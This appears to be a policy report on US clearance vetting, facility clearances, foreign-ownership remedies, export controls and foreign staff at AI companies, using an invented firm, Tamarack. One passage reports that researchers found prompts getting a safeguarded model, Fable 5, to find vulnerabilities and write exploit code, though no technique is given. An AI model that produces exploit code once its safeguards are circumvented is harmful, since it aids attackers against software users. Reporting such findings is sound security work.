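Until recently, the government reinvestigated clearance holders every few years and relied largely on them and the people around them to report problems in between. Continuous vetting has replaced this system, and DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Automated systems now check criminal, financial and other records throughout the year and raise an alert when something changes. The FBI's Rap Back service supplies some of these alerts by notifying DCSA when someone whose fingerprints it holds is arrested. DCSA (2026) announced in February that it was extending Rap Back across the contractor workforce, starting with people whose fingerprints are already on file.

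Continuous vetting produces more alerts than officials can comfortably handle. Czyz told Congress that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 by the middle of 2025. Between April and June 2026, DCSA's open investigations prompted by alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000. About 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs, and their employers complain that nobody can tell them how long an alert takes to resolve. Some staff keep working with secrets while an alert is open but cannot move to another contract. This is bad for security, because it leaves a dangerous person with access and stops a harmless one from changing contracts. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that DCSA is now gathering data on how it manages alerts.

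Records don't show everything, so clearance holders must also report on themselves. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which also took effect in June 2017, requires them to report unofficial foreign travel, normally in advance, and any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection or personal obligation. They must also report suspicious approaches, including attempts to draw classified information out of them. People with Top Secret clearance must also report foreign property, foreign bank accounts and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more.

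Under these rules, the researcher has to report a visit to their parents and a new relationship with a colleague on a work visa. A conference in Singapore generally has to be reported too, because travel for a private employer isn't official government business. If the company lets staff sell some of their shares, the researcher would do well to report the proceeds before an automated check finds them. The researcher doesn't have to give up any of this, but the reports give the government a running account of the ties that a foreign intelligence service would look for.

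### Why the published waiting times disagree

Official figures for how long a Top Secret clearance takes range from 57 to 243 days, mostly because they count different things.

| What the figure covers | Period | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA investigation only, fastest 90% of cases, as first published | Jan–Mar 2026 | 57 | 44 | Performance Accountability Council |
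| The same measure, as republished a quarter later | Jan–Mar 2026 | 90 | 51 | Performance Accountability Council |
| DCSA investigation only, fastest 90% | Apr–Jun 2026 | 67 | 49 | Performance Accountability Council |
| DCSA investigation only, all cases | Apr–Jun 2026 | 82 | 57 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Whole process, government-wide, fastest 90% | Oct–Dec 2025 | 205 | 92 | Performance Accountability Council |
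| Whole process, contractor staff, fastest 90% | Oct–Dec 2025 | 227 | 156 | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole process, contractor staff, all cases | Apr–Jun 2026 | 243 | 197 | ClearanceJobs |

News reports in the spring said that investigations were taking 57 days, the fastest in over a decade. That figure left out the paperwork beforehand, the decision afterwards and the slowest tenth of cases. The council's next report gives 90 days for the same measure in the same quarter, without explaining the change. The 57 days was originally described as the speed reached "by the end of the quarter", so 90 may be the average for all three months. Either way, investigations got much faster, down from 157 days in the summer of 2025.

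A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days for employees of an AI company, because they are contractor staff and need the whole process. Initiation takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, with 21, 59 and 117 days for the same stages. ClearanceJobs warns against comparing these totals with the older figures of 227 and 156 days because the new ones include the slow cases, so the difference is not an exact measure of how much the wait grew.

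The adjudication stage is long partly because DCSA has cut its number of open investigations, from about 259,000 in September 2024 to 101,000 in March 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) reported a fall of 56 per cent between President Trump's inauguration and the end of 2025. The finished cases all went to the adjudicators, who by March had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases. DCSA expected to clear the simple ones quickly and speed up by the following quarter, though the 126-day figure suggests it hadn't yet done so.

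Open investigations have also started to pile up again. The council's main report puts the number at 121,000 by June, while its supplement puts it at more than 152,000. The supplement attributes the backlog to alerts from continuous vetting and a surge in requests from the armed forces and other agencies. Neither document explains the difference between the two figures. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the federal cybersecurity agency was still waiting for clearances for about 250 recruits.

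GAO checked 42 statistics on waiting times from one quarter of 2024 and found 36 inaccurate, a third of them by 20 per cent or more. Most of the errors came from one mistake at DCSA, which was supposed to exclude the slowest 10 per cent of cases overall and average the rest. It also excluded the slowest 10 per cent within each stage, so a case that was slow only in adjudication counted towards the overall average but not the adjudication average. This made every stage look quicker than it was, and as a result officials wrongly recorded the Pentagon as meeting a target for contractor staff.

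GAO chose its seven agencies deliberately, so its error rate doesn't necessarily apply to the whole government, but the mistake affected the timing figures for 95 per cent of clearances. The council published these figures from 2020 to 2024. DCSA corrected the method for data from October 2024, so the mistake doesn't affect the table. However, GAO found that intelligence officials still had no proper process for checking what agencies send them. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reports that GAO was still pressing for action on vetting in July 2026.

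The council's latest chart shows the time for the whole process, government-wide, improving sharply to 148 days for Top Secret and 85 for Secret between January and March 2026. But Jones points out that the previous report gave the same two numbers as projections, so they may not be measurements. Even correct counts can leave out part of the process. The data GAO examined counted from when the applicant submitted the form, which excluded up to 15 days spent filling it in and correcting it.

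The council aims to complete the whole process in 75 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret, but all published processing times are much longer. The law no longer sets a deadline, since Congress repealed the 60-day standard in December 2023.

Averages are a poor guide for someone like the researcher. If the fastest 90 per cent of Top Secret investigations took 67 days on average last spring and all of them together averaged 82, the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days, before adjudication began. The government doesn't publish who is in that tenth, but it probably includes many people with relatives overseas and years of foreign records to check.

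## How a company is cleared

Before an AI company's engineers can use their personal clearances on a classified contract, the company needs its own facility clearance. Despite the name, this clearance applies to a legal entity, not a building, so a firm can hold one without owning a secure room. Good physical security is not enough to get one, because the government must also have a reason to give the firm access to classified information.

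Facility clearances fall under the National Industrial Security Program, which a presidential order created in 1993 to replace the separate schemes various agencies ran for their contractors. Its rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2024), 32 CFR Part 117. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), DCSA runs the programme for the Pentagon and 35 other agencies, covering an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of US classified contracts. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities.

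### Finding a sponsor

A company, like a person, needs a sponsor, which must show that the company requires classified access for a legitimate government purpose. This need can arise before any contract exists, for example when bidders have to read classified requirements. But Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances* (2026) describes a "catch-22" for newcomers, in which a company needs classified information to show that its product would be useful but cannot get it until someone has a classified job for the company.

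In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, began a three-year pilot called CLASS ACT. It sponsors selected companies for a Top Secret facility clearance before they have a classified contract. The first round is for equipment to counter unmanned craft at sea, so a developer of general-purpose AI models would probably have to wait for a later one.

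Once DCSA accepts a sponsor's request, the company has 20 days to submit its documents, according to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. These include its founding papers, a chart showing each owner's percentage, a security agreement with the government, a form declaring foreign interests, and a list of key managers. DCSA examines every tier of ownership above the applicant, including private equity backers. The company must also be organised under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest dealing.

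### The people in charge

Three officials must hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's. The senior management official is accountable for the whole operation and cannot delegate that accountability. The facility security officer runs security from day to day, and a third official runs the insider threat programme. One employee may fill more than one of these posts, and all three must normally be US citizens.

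DCSA can also require clearances for other people with power over the company, such as a majority shareholder or a director, or it can let the company's board formally exclude them. The board does this by resolving that the person will not have classified access and does not hold a position from which they could harm the company's classified work.

The insider threat programme has to bring together information from the company's personnel, security and computing departments that might reveal a dangerous employee. Cleared staff take annual training on how foreign intelligence services recruit people and which warning signs to report. The company also inspects its own security every year, and the senior management official certifies the result in writing.

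### Rooms and networks

A facility clearance allows a company's staff to see classified material, but the company needs separate approval to keep any on its premises. About 5,000 facilities, 40 per cent of the programme, keep no classified material on site, and their staff work at government sites or in other contractors' secure rooms. An AI company could start this way if its engineers only need to look after a model on the customer's network.

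Industry representatives told the March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC that official approval of a secure room takes 12 to 18 months. Since January, companies that follow DCSA's procedures have been able to approve their own open storage areas, where classified material can stay out of a safe. In September the Pentagon announced about 50 mobile secure rooms, which it will station around the country for suppliers to use. Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors* (2026) notes that a company still needs a facility clearance to do classified work in one.

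Assessing and authorising a contractor's classified computer system takes less time. DCSA took 64 days on average, against a limit of 90, and about 4,550 such systems were active in March. Small contractors and universities can also rent classified computing from a provider under a pilot scheme that Congress created. Training a large model on secret data would be harder, because it needs far more processors than ordinary classified office work.

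### The test for foreign ownership, control or influence

A company fails the test for foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence* applies this to any such power "whether or not exercised", so an investor who has never interfered can still cause a company to fail. A company that fails can still become eligible once it has put measures in place that satisfy DCSA. The government's stated policy is to welcome foreign investment where security allows.

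The company declares its foreign interests on Standard Form 328, and any "yes" on the form can lead DCSA to examine how serious the interest is. Officials consider whether a foreign government owns part of the company, the size of the foreign stake, and the sensitivity of the information the company would see. They also look at records of spying against American targets, past unauthorized technology transfers, and any security agreements between the two countries.

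Foreign influence can also come from debt, contracts or income. A company that depends on a foreign lender may have to change the loan, and one that earns much of its money from a single foreign customer may have to find other customers. DCSA can also require a company to separate the part of the business that does classified work from the rest.

### From a board resolution to a proxy board

DCSA describes its standard remedies for ownership problems in *Mitigation Agreements*. Corporate Compliance Insights ranks them from least to most intrusive in the order below, ending with a proxy agreement.

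| Remedy | When DCSA may use it | What the foreign investor keeps | Extra limit on classified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor cannot appoint a director (for example, a British citizen with 10% of the votes) | Its shares and votes | None |
| Security control agreement | The investor can appoint a director but does not control the company (for example, a Danish firm with 25%) | Its seat on the board | None |
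| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | A minority of board seats and a voice in the business | Top Secret and other specially protected information may require a finding that access is in the national interest |
| Voting trust or proxy agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | The financial benefit, and a veto over a few major decisions | None |

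In a board resolution, the directors name the foreign shareholder and certify each year that it can be kept away from classified information. A security control agreement goes further and requires at least one outside director, a cleared American with no ties to the company or the investor. A special security agreement requires three outside directors, who must outnumber the investor's representatives.

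Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner gives up its votes to three cleared US citizens, who live in the United States and have no previous connection with the company or its owner. They vote the shares as they think best, and need the owner's consent only to sell the company or a large part of its assets, merge it, pledge its assets or shares as security, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy. A voting trust works in almost the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the shares.

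A company may lose access to Top Secret work if its foreign owner keeps a say in running it under a special security agreement. The owner can avoid this by giving up its votes. A foreign investor might accept that in a company whose main business is defence, but one that wants a say in the direction of a commercial AI company would give up a great deal for one government contract.

Every agreement stricter than a board resolution also requires a security committee of cleared directors and a technology control plan, which explains how the company will keep non-citizen staff and visitors away from information they aren't allowed to see. The company may have to separate its email and networks from its foreign owner's and show that it does not share an address with the owner. DCSA reviews the arrangement every year.

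### An invented AI company

Suppose a company called Tamarack trains general-purpose models in San Francisco. A foreign government's investment fund owns 12 per cent of the voting shares and appoints one of the nine directors. The chief scientist is a Canadian citizen who also sits on the board. Tamarack has research offices in London and Zurich, and everyone works from one code base. The Pentagon wants Tamarack to adapt its best model using Top Secret data, and agrees to sponsor the company for a clearance.

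The American chief executive would be the senior management official and would need a Top Secret clearance. The rules allow a temporary exclusion during the investigation, but not a permanent one. If the chief executive were refused clearance, Tamarack would have to replace them, give up the contract, or put the work in a separate company with a different head.

The chief scientist could not get an ordinary clearance, and the limited access that the rules occasionally allow a non-citizen does not extend to Top Secret. The board would therefore have to pass a resolution excluding the chief scientist and stating that they are not in a position to harm the company's classified work. But Tamarack's chief scientist decides which models it builds and who works on them. To make the statement true, the company would have to put someone else in charge of the Pentagon project and give that person enough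 staff and computing power to run it independently.

The fund can appoint a director but does not control the company, so a security control agreement would probably suffice. Tamarack would add a cleared outside director, set up the security committee and keep the fund's director out of classified discussions. If the fund gave up its seat, a board resolution might be enough. Either way, DCSA would ask which government was behind the fund, whether that government spies on the United States, and what other ties there were. If the fund were paying for a Tamarack data centre in its own country, for instance, the company might have to renegotiate that deal too.

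Tamarack's London and Zurich offices could not take part in the classified work, because a cleared company must be located in the United States. Tamarack could keep them, but it would need a plan to stop their staff from accessing anything classified, including when they visited San Francisco.

The shared code base is the most difficult part. Tamarack could not put classified data in it, or any code that revealed such data. But engineers in Zurich could go on writing ordinary code for the Pentagon's network, since this would not show them any secrets, and one of them could plant a flaw in it. The technology control plan would not prevent this, because it covers what foreign staff can see, not what they can contribute. Tamarack would need cleared engineers to check a large amount of code before it moved to the Pentagon's network.

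### A cleared subsidiary

Tamarack could avoid much of this by creating a subsidiary, Tamarack Federal, with its own American chief executive, security officer, cleared engineers and classified network. DCSA assesses a parent and its subsidiary separately. If it decided that the parent also needed a clearance, that clearance would have to be at least as high as the subsidiary's. Otherwise, the subsidiary's board could formally exclude the parent, since the rules allow it to exclude companies as well as people. DCSA would still trace the fund's stake through the parent, and might want outside directors on the subsidiary's board.

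Material would then move only from the parent to the subsidiary. The parent would send copies of its model and code, and the subsidiary's staff would check them and adapt the model on Top Secret data. The adapted model would stay on the classified network. An engineer who later returned to commercial work could not take back any technique that revealed something classified, even if it would improve the company's main product. This arrangement would let the chief scientist, the fund's director and the researchers in London and Zurich carry on as before.

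This would protect the government's secrets reasonably well, but it would do almost nothing to protect Tamarack's weights. The subsidiary's copy would sit on a classified network that only cleared staff could reach, while the original stayed on commercial servers that people in three countries use every day. A spy would go after the original. If a researcher in Zurich copied it, that would expose no classified information, and the subsidiary would not have broken the rules its clearance depends on.

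Clearing the parent as well would not solve this problem. Tamarack's commercial weights are not classified, so even a fully cleared Tamarack could guard them poorly without breaking the programme's rules. The rule against stockpiling clearances would also prevent it from clearing its whole research staff.

The ownership remedies would give the weights limited protection. Security agreements also cover export-controlled information, so if export rules applied to the weights, the agreement would help keep them from the fund. A proxy board would go further by taking away the owner's votes across the whole company. But both measures restrict the investor, and neither would stop a researcher from stealing the weights.

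The Pentagon is also trying to extend the ownership test beyond classified work. A rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2026) in May would require companies bidding for most contracts worth more than $5 million to disclose their foreign interests, even if none of the work was classified. Companies with a risk that could be reduced would have to agree to reduce it within 90 days of winning the contract. Commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior official found a security risk in the data, systems or processes involved. An AI company selling ordinary access to its model would probably be exempt at first, but one handling sensitive military data might not be. The rule was still not final when *Unclassified Defense Contractors*, by Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, described it after comments closed in July.

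### How well contractors keep secrets

DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews of contractors in fiscal 2025 and handled 815 security violations during the year. A failure to follow the rules counts as a violation if it could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Nearly 60 per cent were data spills, in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system, and 11.5 per cent involved improper storage, according to *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (Collins, 2026). By September 2025, companies and DCSA had closed about 70 per cent of the cases.

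Contractors reported most of the violations themselves. This suggests many companies take the rules seriously, but it also means the total depends on what they notice and choose to admit. The figures are also a poor measure of espionage, because an employee who steals secrets does not report it. Most of the recorded violations seem to result from carelessness.

Spills would be a particular danger for an AI company that kept classified and commercial work close together. An engineer could cause one by copying an error message from the classified network into the company's chat system. The agency that owns the information decides whether the company can clean the affected drives or must destroy them. Losing drives from a shared training cluster would be much more expensive than losing an office laptop. Contractors have been asking for clearer rules on solid-state drives, and in March the Pentagon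 asked them for examples of spills in data centres.

In September 2025, DCSA also counted 1,032 open vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in a contractor's security that someone could exploit. The largest groups concerned written procedures (22 per cent), training (20 per cent) and decisions about who could see classified information (16 per cent). Computer security accounted for 11 per cent. DCSA said that 78 per cent of all the vulnerabilities had been open for 90 days or less.

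The true number is almost certainly higher, because DCSA does not visit every cleared facility. Pentagon guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, but 4,634 reviews cover little more than a third of the facilities. In 2023 the agency said it had the resources for only 25 to 30 per cent of its required oversight. Its officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late.

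In 2023 DCSA proposed three ways to pay for more reviewers. By September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of them, and its officials said the proposals lacked supporting data. DCSA gained 76 people in fiscal 2025, bringing the industrial security workforce to 479, but more than half of the new posts were at headquarters. A national centre with 58 staff oversees the roughly 5,000 facilities that hold nothing classified on site. DCSA's regional staff criticised the centre in all 12 of GAO's focus groups.

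The Pentagon is considering less frequent reviews, or moving some of the work to the armed services. Neither change would make it easier to add AI companies, whose foreign investors and overseas offices would take longer to assess than those of a typical American parts supplier. The proposed ownership rule would add more work, since the Pentagon estimates it could affect about 37,740 companies.

### NISP 2.0 and contractors' complaints

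Officials and contractors agree that the programme needs updating. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the programme, was collecting recommendations for the president in May 2025, according to its *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025). At the March 2026 meeting, the contractors' spokesperson introduced the planned reform as "NISP 2.0". Contractors said they would use AI to review the whole programme, have experts check the results, and deliver recommendations in about four months. No rules for NISP 2.0 had been drafted at that stage.

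Several of the contractors' complaints would affect a company like Tamarack directly. Companies must answer a question on the foreign interests form about any agreement with a foreign person, and contractors say this takes months of checking through irrelevant commercial deals. An AI company with customers worldwide would have a huge number of agreements to check. Companies must also report significant changes in foreign ownership or influence within 30 days, a deadline they say is too short. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA's database accepts only one change at a time and that approval can take a year. A fast-growing AI company might well bring in new foreign investors before DCSA had approved the last change.

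DCSA is replacing the database and launched the first part of the new system in January 2026, according to its *NI2 (National Industrial Security System, Increment II)*. The agency expects to finish in fiscal 2028. GAO found that DCSA had written the requirements without consulting the people who would use the system.

Contractors also say that DCSA's regional offices apply the rules inconsistently. They say a planned tool for judging whether electronic equipment leaks signals seems to rate every site as high risk, which would force companies into expensive rebuilding. Contractors have had no formal guidance on the presidential orders, issued since January 2025, that removed clearances from former senior intelligence officials who sit on company boards. That matters to any company under a security agreement, because its outside directors must hold clearances for the agreement to work.

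## Staff who are not citizens

Tamarack's chief scientist could not get an ordinary clearance because Executive Order 12968 reserves eligibility for US citizens, however long a non-citizen has lived in the country. Most defence contractors can follow this rule because they can recruit enough Americans. An AI company that applied it to everyone who works on its models would lose a large part of its research staff.

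### The citizenship rule and its exception

DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the one real exception to the citizenship requirement, a Limited Access Authorization. It lets a non-citizen see classified information up to Secret for a single programme or project, and DCSA cancels it when the project ends. It does not count as a clearance, so the holder cannot take it to another contract.

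The conditions for giving a non-citizen access are strict. According to a Pentagon checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways, the person must have an unusual skill that a specific Pentagon project urgently needs, and no citizen who has or could get a clearance can be available to do the work. The checklist also excludes anyone who represents a foreign government and rules out interim access. Under the 1995 order, officials must also be able to investigate the past ten years of the person's life, and the person may see only information that the United States could release to their country of citizenship. A Canadian who studied in Toronto might meet both of the order's requirements, but a Chinese citizen would almost certainly fail the second.

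An AI company could plausibly argue that its chief scientist has an unusual skill, but it would struggle to show that no American could do the job.

A narrower exception lets citizens of NATO countries who work for cleared US companies see NATO secrets on NATO contracts, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Cleared Individuals and Facilities*, a page archived in 2020.

Otherwise, the only route to a clearance is to become a citizen. A permanent resident must normally wait five years before applying for citizenship, or three if married to a citizen. People born in India or China can also wait many years for permanent residence. A company that hires a new Chinese graduate in 2026 may be unable to sponsor them for a clearance until well into the 2030s.

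### How many AI researchers the rule would exclude

AI companies do not publish their employees' nationalities, so the debate relies on figures for researchers in general. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. This includes naturalised citizens and US-born citizens with foreign degrees, who could hold a clearance. The share whom the citizenship rule would exclude must therefore be smaller, though the estimate does not show by how much.

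The other common figure comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, by the think tank MacroPolo. According to Just Security, the tracker found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. These two percentages seem to describe different groups. In the edition published in 2024, which was based on papers at NeurIPS 2022, 38 per cent was the Chinese-educated share of top researchers working at American institutions. The worldwide share was 47 per cent, up from 29 per cent in 2019.

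The figure for American institutions is more useful here. Researchers there with Chinese first degrees slightly outnumbered those with American ones, at 37 per cent. But a first degree does not establish citizenship, and many of these people may since have become US citizens.

Claims about the companies themselves are vaguer. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that a large fraction of researchers at leading American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including company researchers and executives, but give no figure. In April 2026 two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, asked nine companies how many Chinese nationals they employed, how many of those employees had privileged access to weights, and which roles, if any, were closed to Chinese nationals (Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks Raises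 Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The senators wanted answers by May 26, but that summer Just Security could still find no public figures from the companies.

### What defence firms use instead

Export law governs how American companies employ foreigners to work with sensitive but unclassified technology. The Commerce Department's rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads controlled chipmaking designs in Texas, the company counts as having exported them to China. The rules do not treat permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum as foreign persons, so showing the designs to an engineer with a green card would not be an export.

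A company needs a licence for a deemed export if it would need one to send the same technology abroad. Each application covers one employee and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be diverted. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work until it has the licence. Nationals of partner countries can work with some technology without a licence, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

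Companies handle this day to day through a technology control plan. Commerce looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. In most industries, a plan mainly controls who can open which files. A Just Security article points out that this would miss much of the risk at an AI company, because an internal model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored. For example, an employee testing an unreleased model on chemical weapons might receive such information in a reply. The article therefore recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the replies.

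Weapons fall under stricter rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Commerce considers a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while ITAR counts every citizenship the person has ever held. Someone who left China as a child and became Canadian is therefore treated as Canadian under Commerce's rules, but as both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR. ITAR's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests keeping these employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, without barring them from models generally.

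One part of ITAR, section 126.18, works more like a clearance investigation. Under it, nationality alone does not bar someone from defence technology. A company can rely on a clearance from its own government, or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, or business and financial ties. The section applies to approved recipients abroad, such as a British manufacturer with a Chinese-born engineer, so it doesn't cover an AI company in San Francisco. It is still a useful precedent, because the US government has accepted that contacts and conduct can matter more than nationality, even for weapons.

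These rules protect only technology that the government has decided to control. A Biden-era rule would have added some model weights to the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Until June 2026, export law gave an AI company little reason to restrict foreign employees unless the company's work involved some other controlled subject.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's action to the researchers' report.

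A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, required the company to obtain a licence before providing either of two models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

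Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the flaw was serious. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same ones. According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

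Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a June 26 letter that lifted the licence requirement for them and for a list of approved organisations, including those organisations' foreign staff. Controls on Fable 5 lasted until June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to it the next day.

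The government was worried about people misusing the model, and nothing in the public record suggests that it acted because it suspected those employees. Anthropic responded by training a better filter, which would not prevent theft by an employee. When the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what had changed to address access by foreign nationals. The episode is therefore poor evidence that foreign staff are dangerous, but it showed that one letter could stop them working on their own company's models.

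The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it needs a licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and then applied it to foreigners of every nationality. A deemed export also requires the "release" of technology or source code, and Commerce decided in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code.

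Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. But its rules exclude a program's machine-readable form from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. According to the essay, access to the weights themselves probably is a release. The government's theory was therefore stronger for the small group of engineers who handle weights directly than for customers, who made up almost everyone affected.

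Nobody has settled these questions. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarizes an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, criticizes the lack of a legal standard for when officials may impose such controls again.

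Just Security, citing The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, reports that administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at all US AI companies from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order of June 2. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told staff after the Anthropic letter that the company had argued forcefully for hiring the best people from anywhere. Yet a week before that letter, a presidential memorandum had directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting their staff. That offer makes most sense if the companies will keep employing people who need vetting.

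The rules treat four imaginary researchers very differently:

| Researcher in San Francisco | US clearance | Commerce's deemed-export rules | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalised US citizen with parents in Shanghai | Eligible, subject to investigation | Do not apply | Not covered |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Not eligible | Do not apply | Not covered, by the letter's term "foreign person" |
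| Canadian on a work visa | Not eligible | Treated as an export to Canada | Barred |
| Canadian on a work visa, formerly a Chinese citizen | Not eligible | Treated as an export to Canada | Barred |

Anthropic described the order as covering every foreign national, which would include the green-card holder. As the letter was worded, however, the order barred the Canadians but not the Chinese citizen.

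### The case for excluding foreign nationals

Supporters of a general ban argue that some states coerce their citizens abroad, often by threatening relatives at home. They say that employers cannot see this happening and could not recover what they lost. They conclude that companies should keep citizens of those states away from the most valuable models altogether.

The evidence of coercion is strongest for China. The senators' letter to the nine companies cites Harris and Harris's findings that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that people with family or money in mainland China are especially easy to pressure. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

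But Harris and Harris say the same pressure reaches US citizens who have these ties. A nationality ban would admit a naturalised engineer with parents in Shanghai and exclude a Canadian whom no hostile state can pressure. Supporters of a ban can reply that nationality is quick to check, and that a Chinese citizen is usually more exposed, since they need Beijing to renew their passport and may have to go home if their visa runs out. That is a fair argument for extra scrutiny of people from a few countries, but it does not justify a ban on all foreigners like the one in June. Even the clearance system does not treat citizenship as enough, because investigators also ask citizens about their relatives abroad.

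Employees can also be recruited to steal secrets without coercion, and money can tempt people of any nationality. The senators cite a former Google engineer, a Chinese national whom a jury convicted in early 2026 of stealing the company's AI secrets. Prosecutors described the engineer as responding to Chinese policies that encourage a domestic AI industry, including programmes that offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space.

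The fullest argument about whether employers can detect the danger concerns government laboratories. In January 2026 eleven Republican senators asked the Energy Department to bar Chinese nationals from its 17 national laboratories. They argued that better vetting would not be enough (Office of Senator Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). They said the department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in fiscal 2024, more than its counterintelligence office could vet. They also said that China hides people's links to the Communist Party, and that someone with no such links today may come under pressure later.

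The point about future pressure is the hardest to answer, because no background check can predict whether someone will be pressured later. Still, an employer can limit what that person could hand over. An AI company probably has far fewer people who can copy weights than the laboratories have Chinese visitors, and it could watch that group closely, regardless of citizenship. Supporters of a ban can correctly reply that this doesn't protect algorithmic insights, which employees can carry out in their heads, but that is also true of American employees.

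The claim about irreversible loss is true of weights. The letter to the nine companies compares stealing weights to taking a finished product instead of a blueprint, and a company cannot recall the copy. But exclusion can cause irreversible losses too. In 1950 the US government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California who had applied for citizenship. After five years under restriction, Qian left for China and led its missile programme. An AI researcher whom an American company excludes would also take years of know-how to the next employer, and Just Security notes that Chinese recruitment programmes are looking for such people.

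Supporters might answer that companies could keep foreign researchers and bar them only from the weights. This is the most defensible version of their proposal, and it would be much less burdensome than a general ban. But it is hard to do research on a model without running it, and the June directive covered running models too. A company that kept the weights on locked-down servers and let researchers use the model through a monitored connection would get most of the protection without sorting its staff by nationality.

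Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) describes the GATE Act, a bill that would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the national laboratories. The energy secretary could grant a waiver where the benefits outweighed the risks, but would have to tell Congress within 30 days. In fiscal 2025 the laboratories had about 1,300 Chinese nationals on long-term research assignments and formally employed about 2,100. Even the government, which has its own counterintelligence office, has kept employing Chinese citizens at sites where other people design nuclear weapons, though it does not clear them for that work.

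### Britain looks at residence

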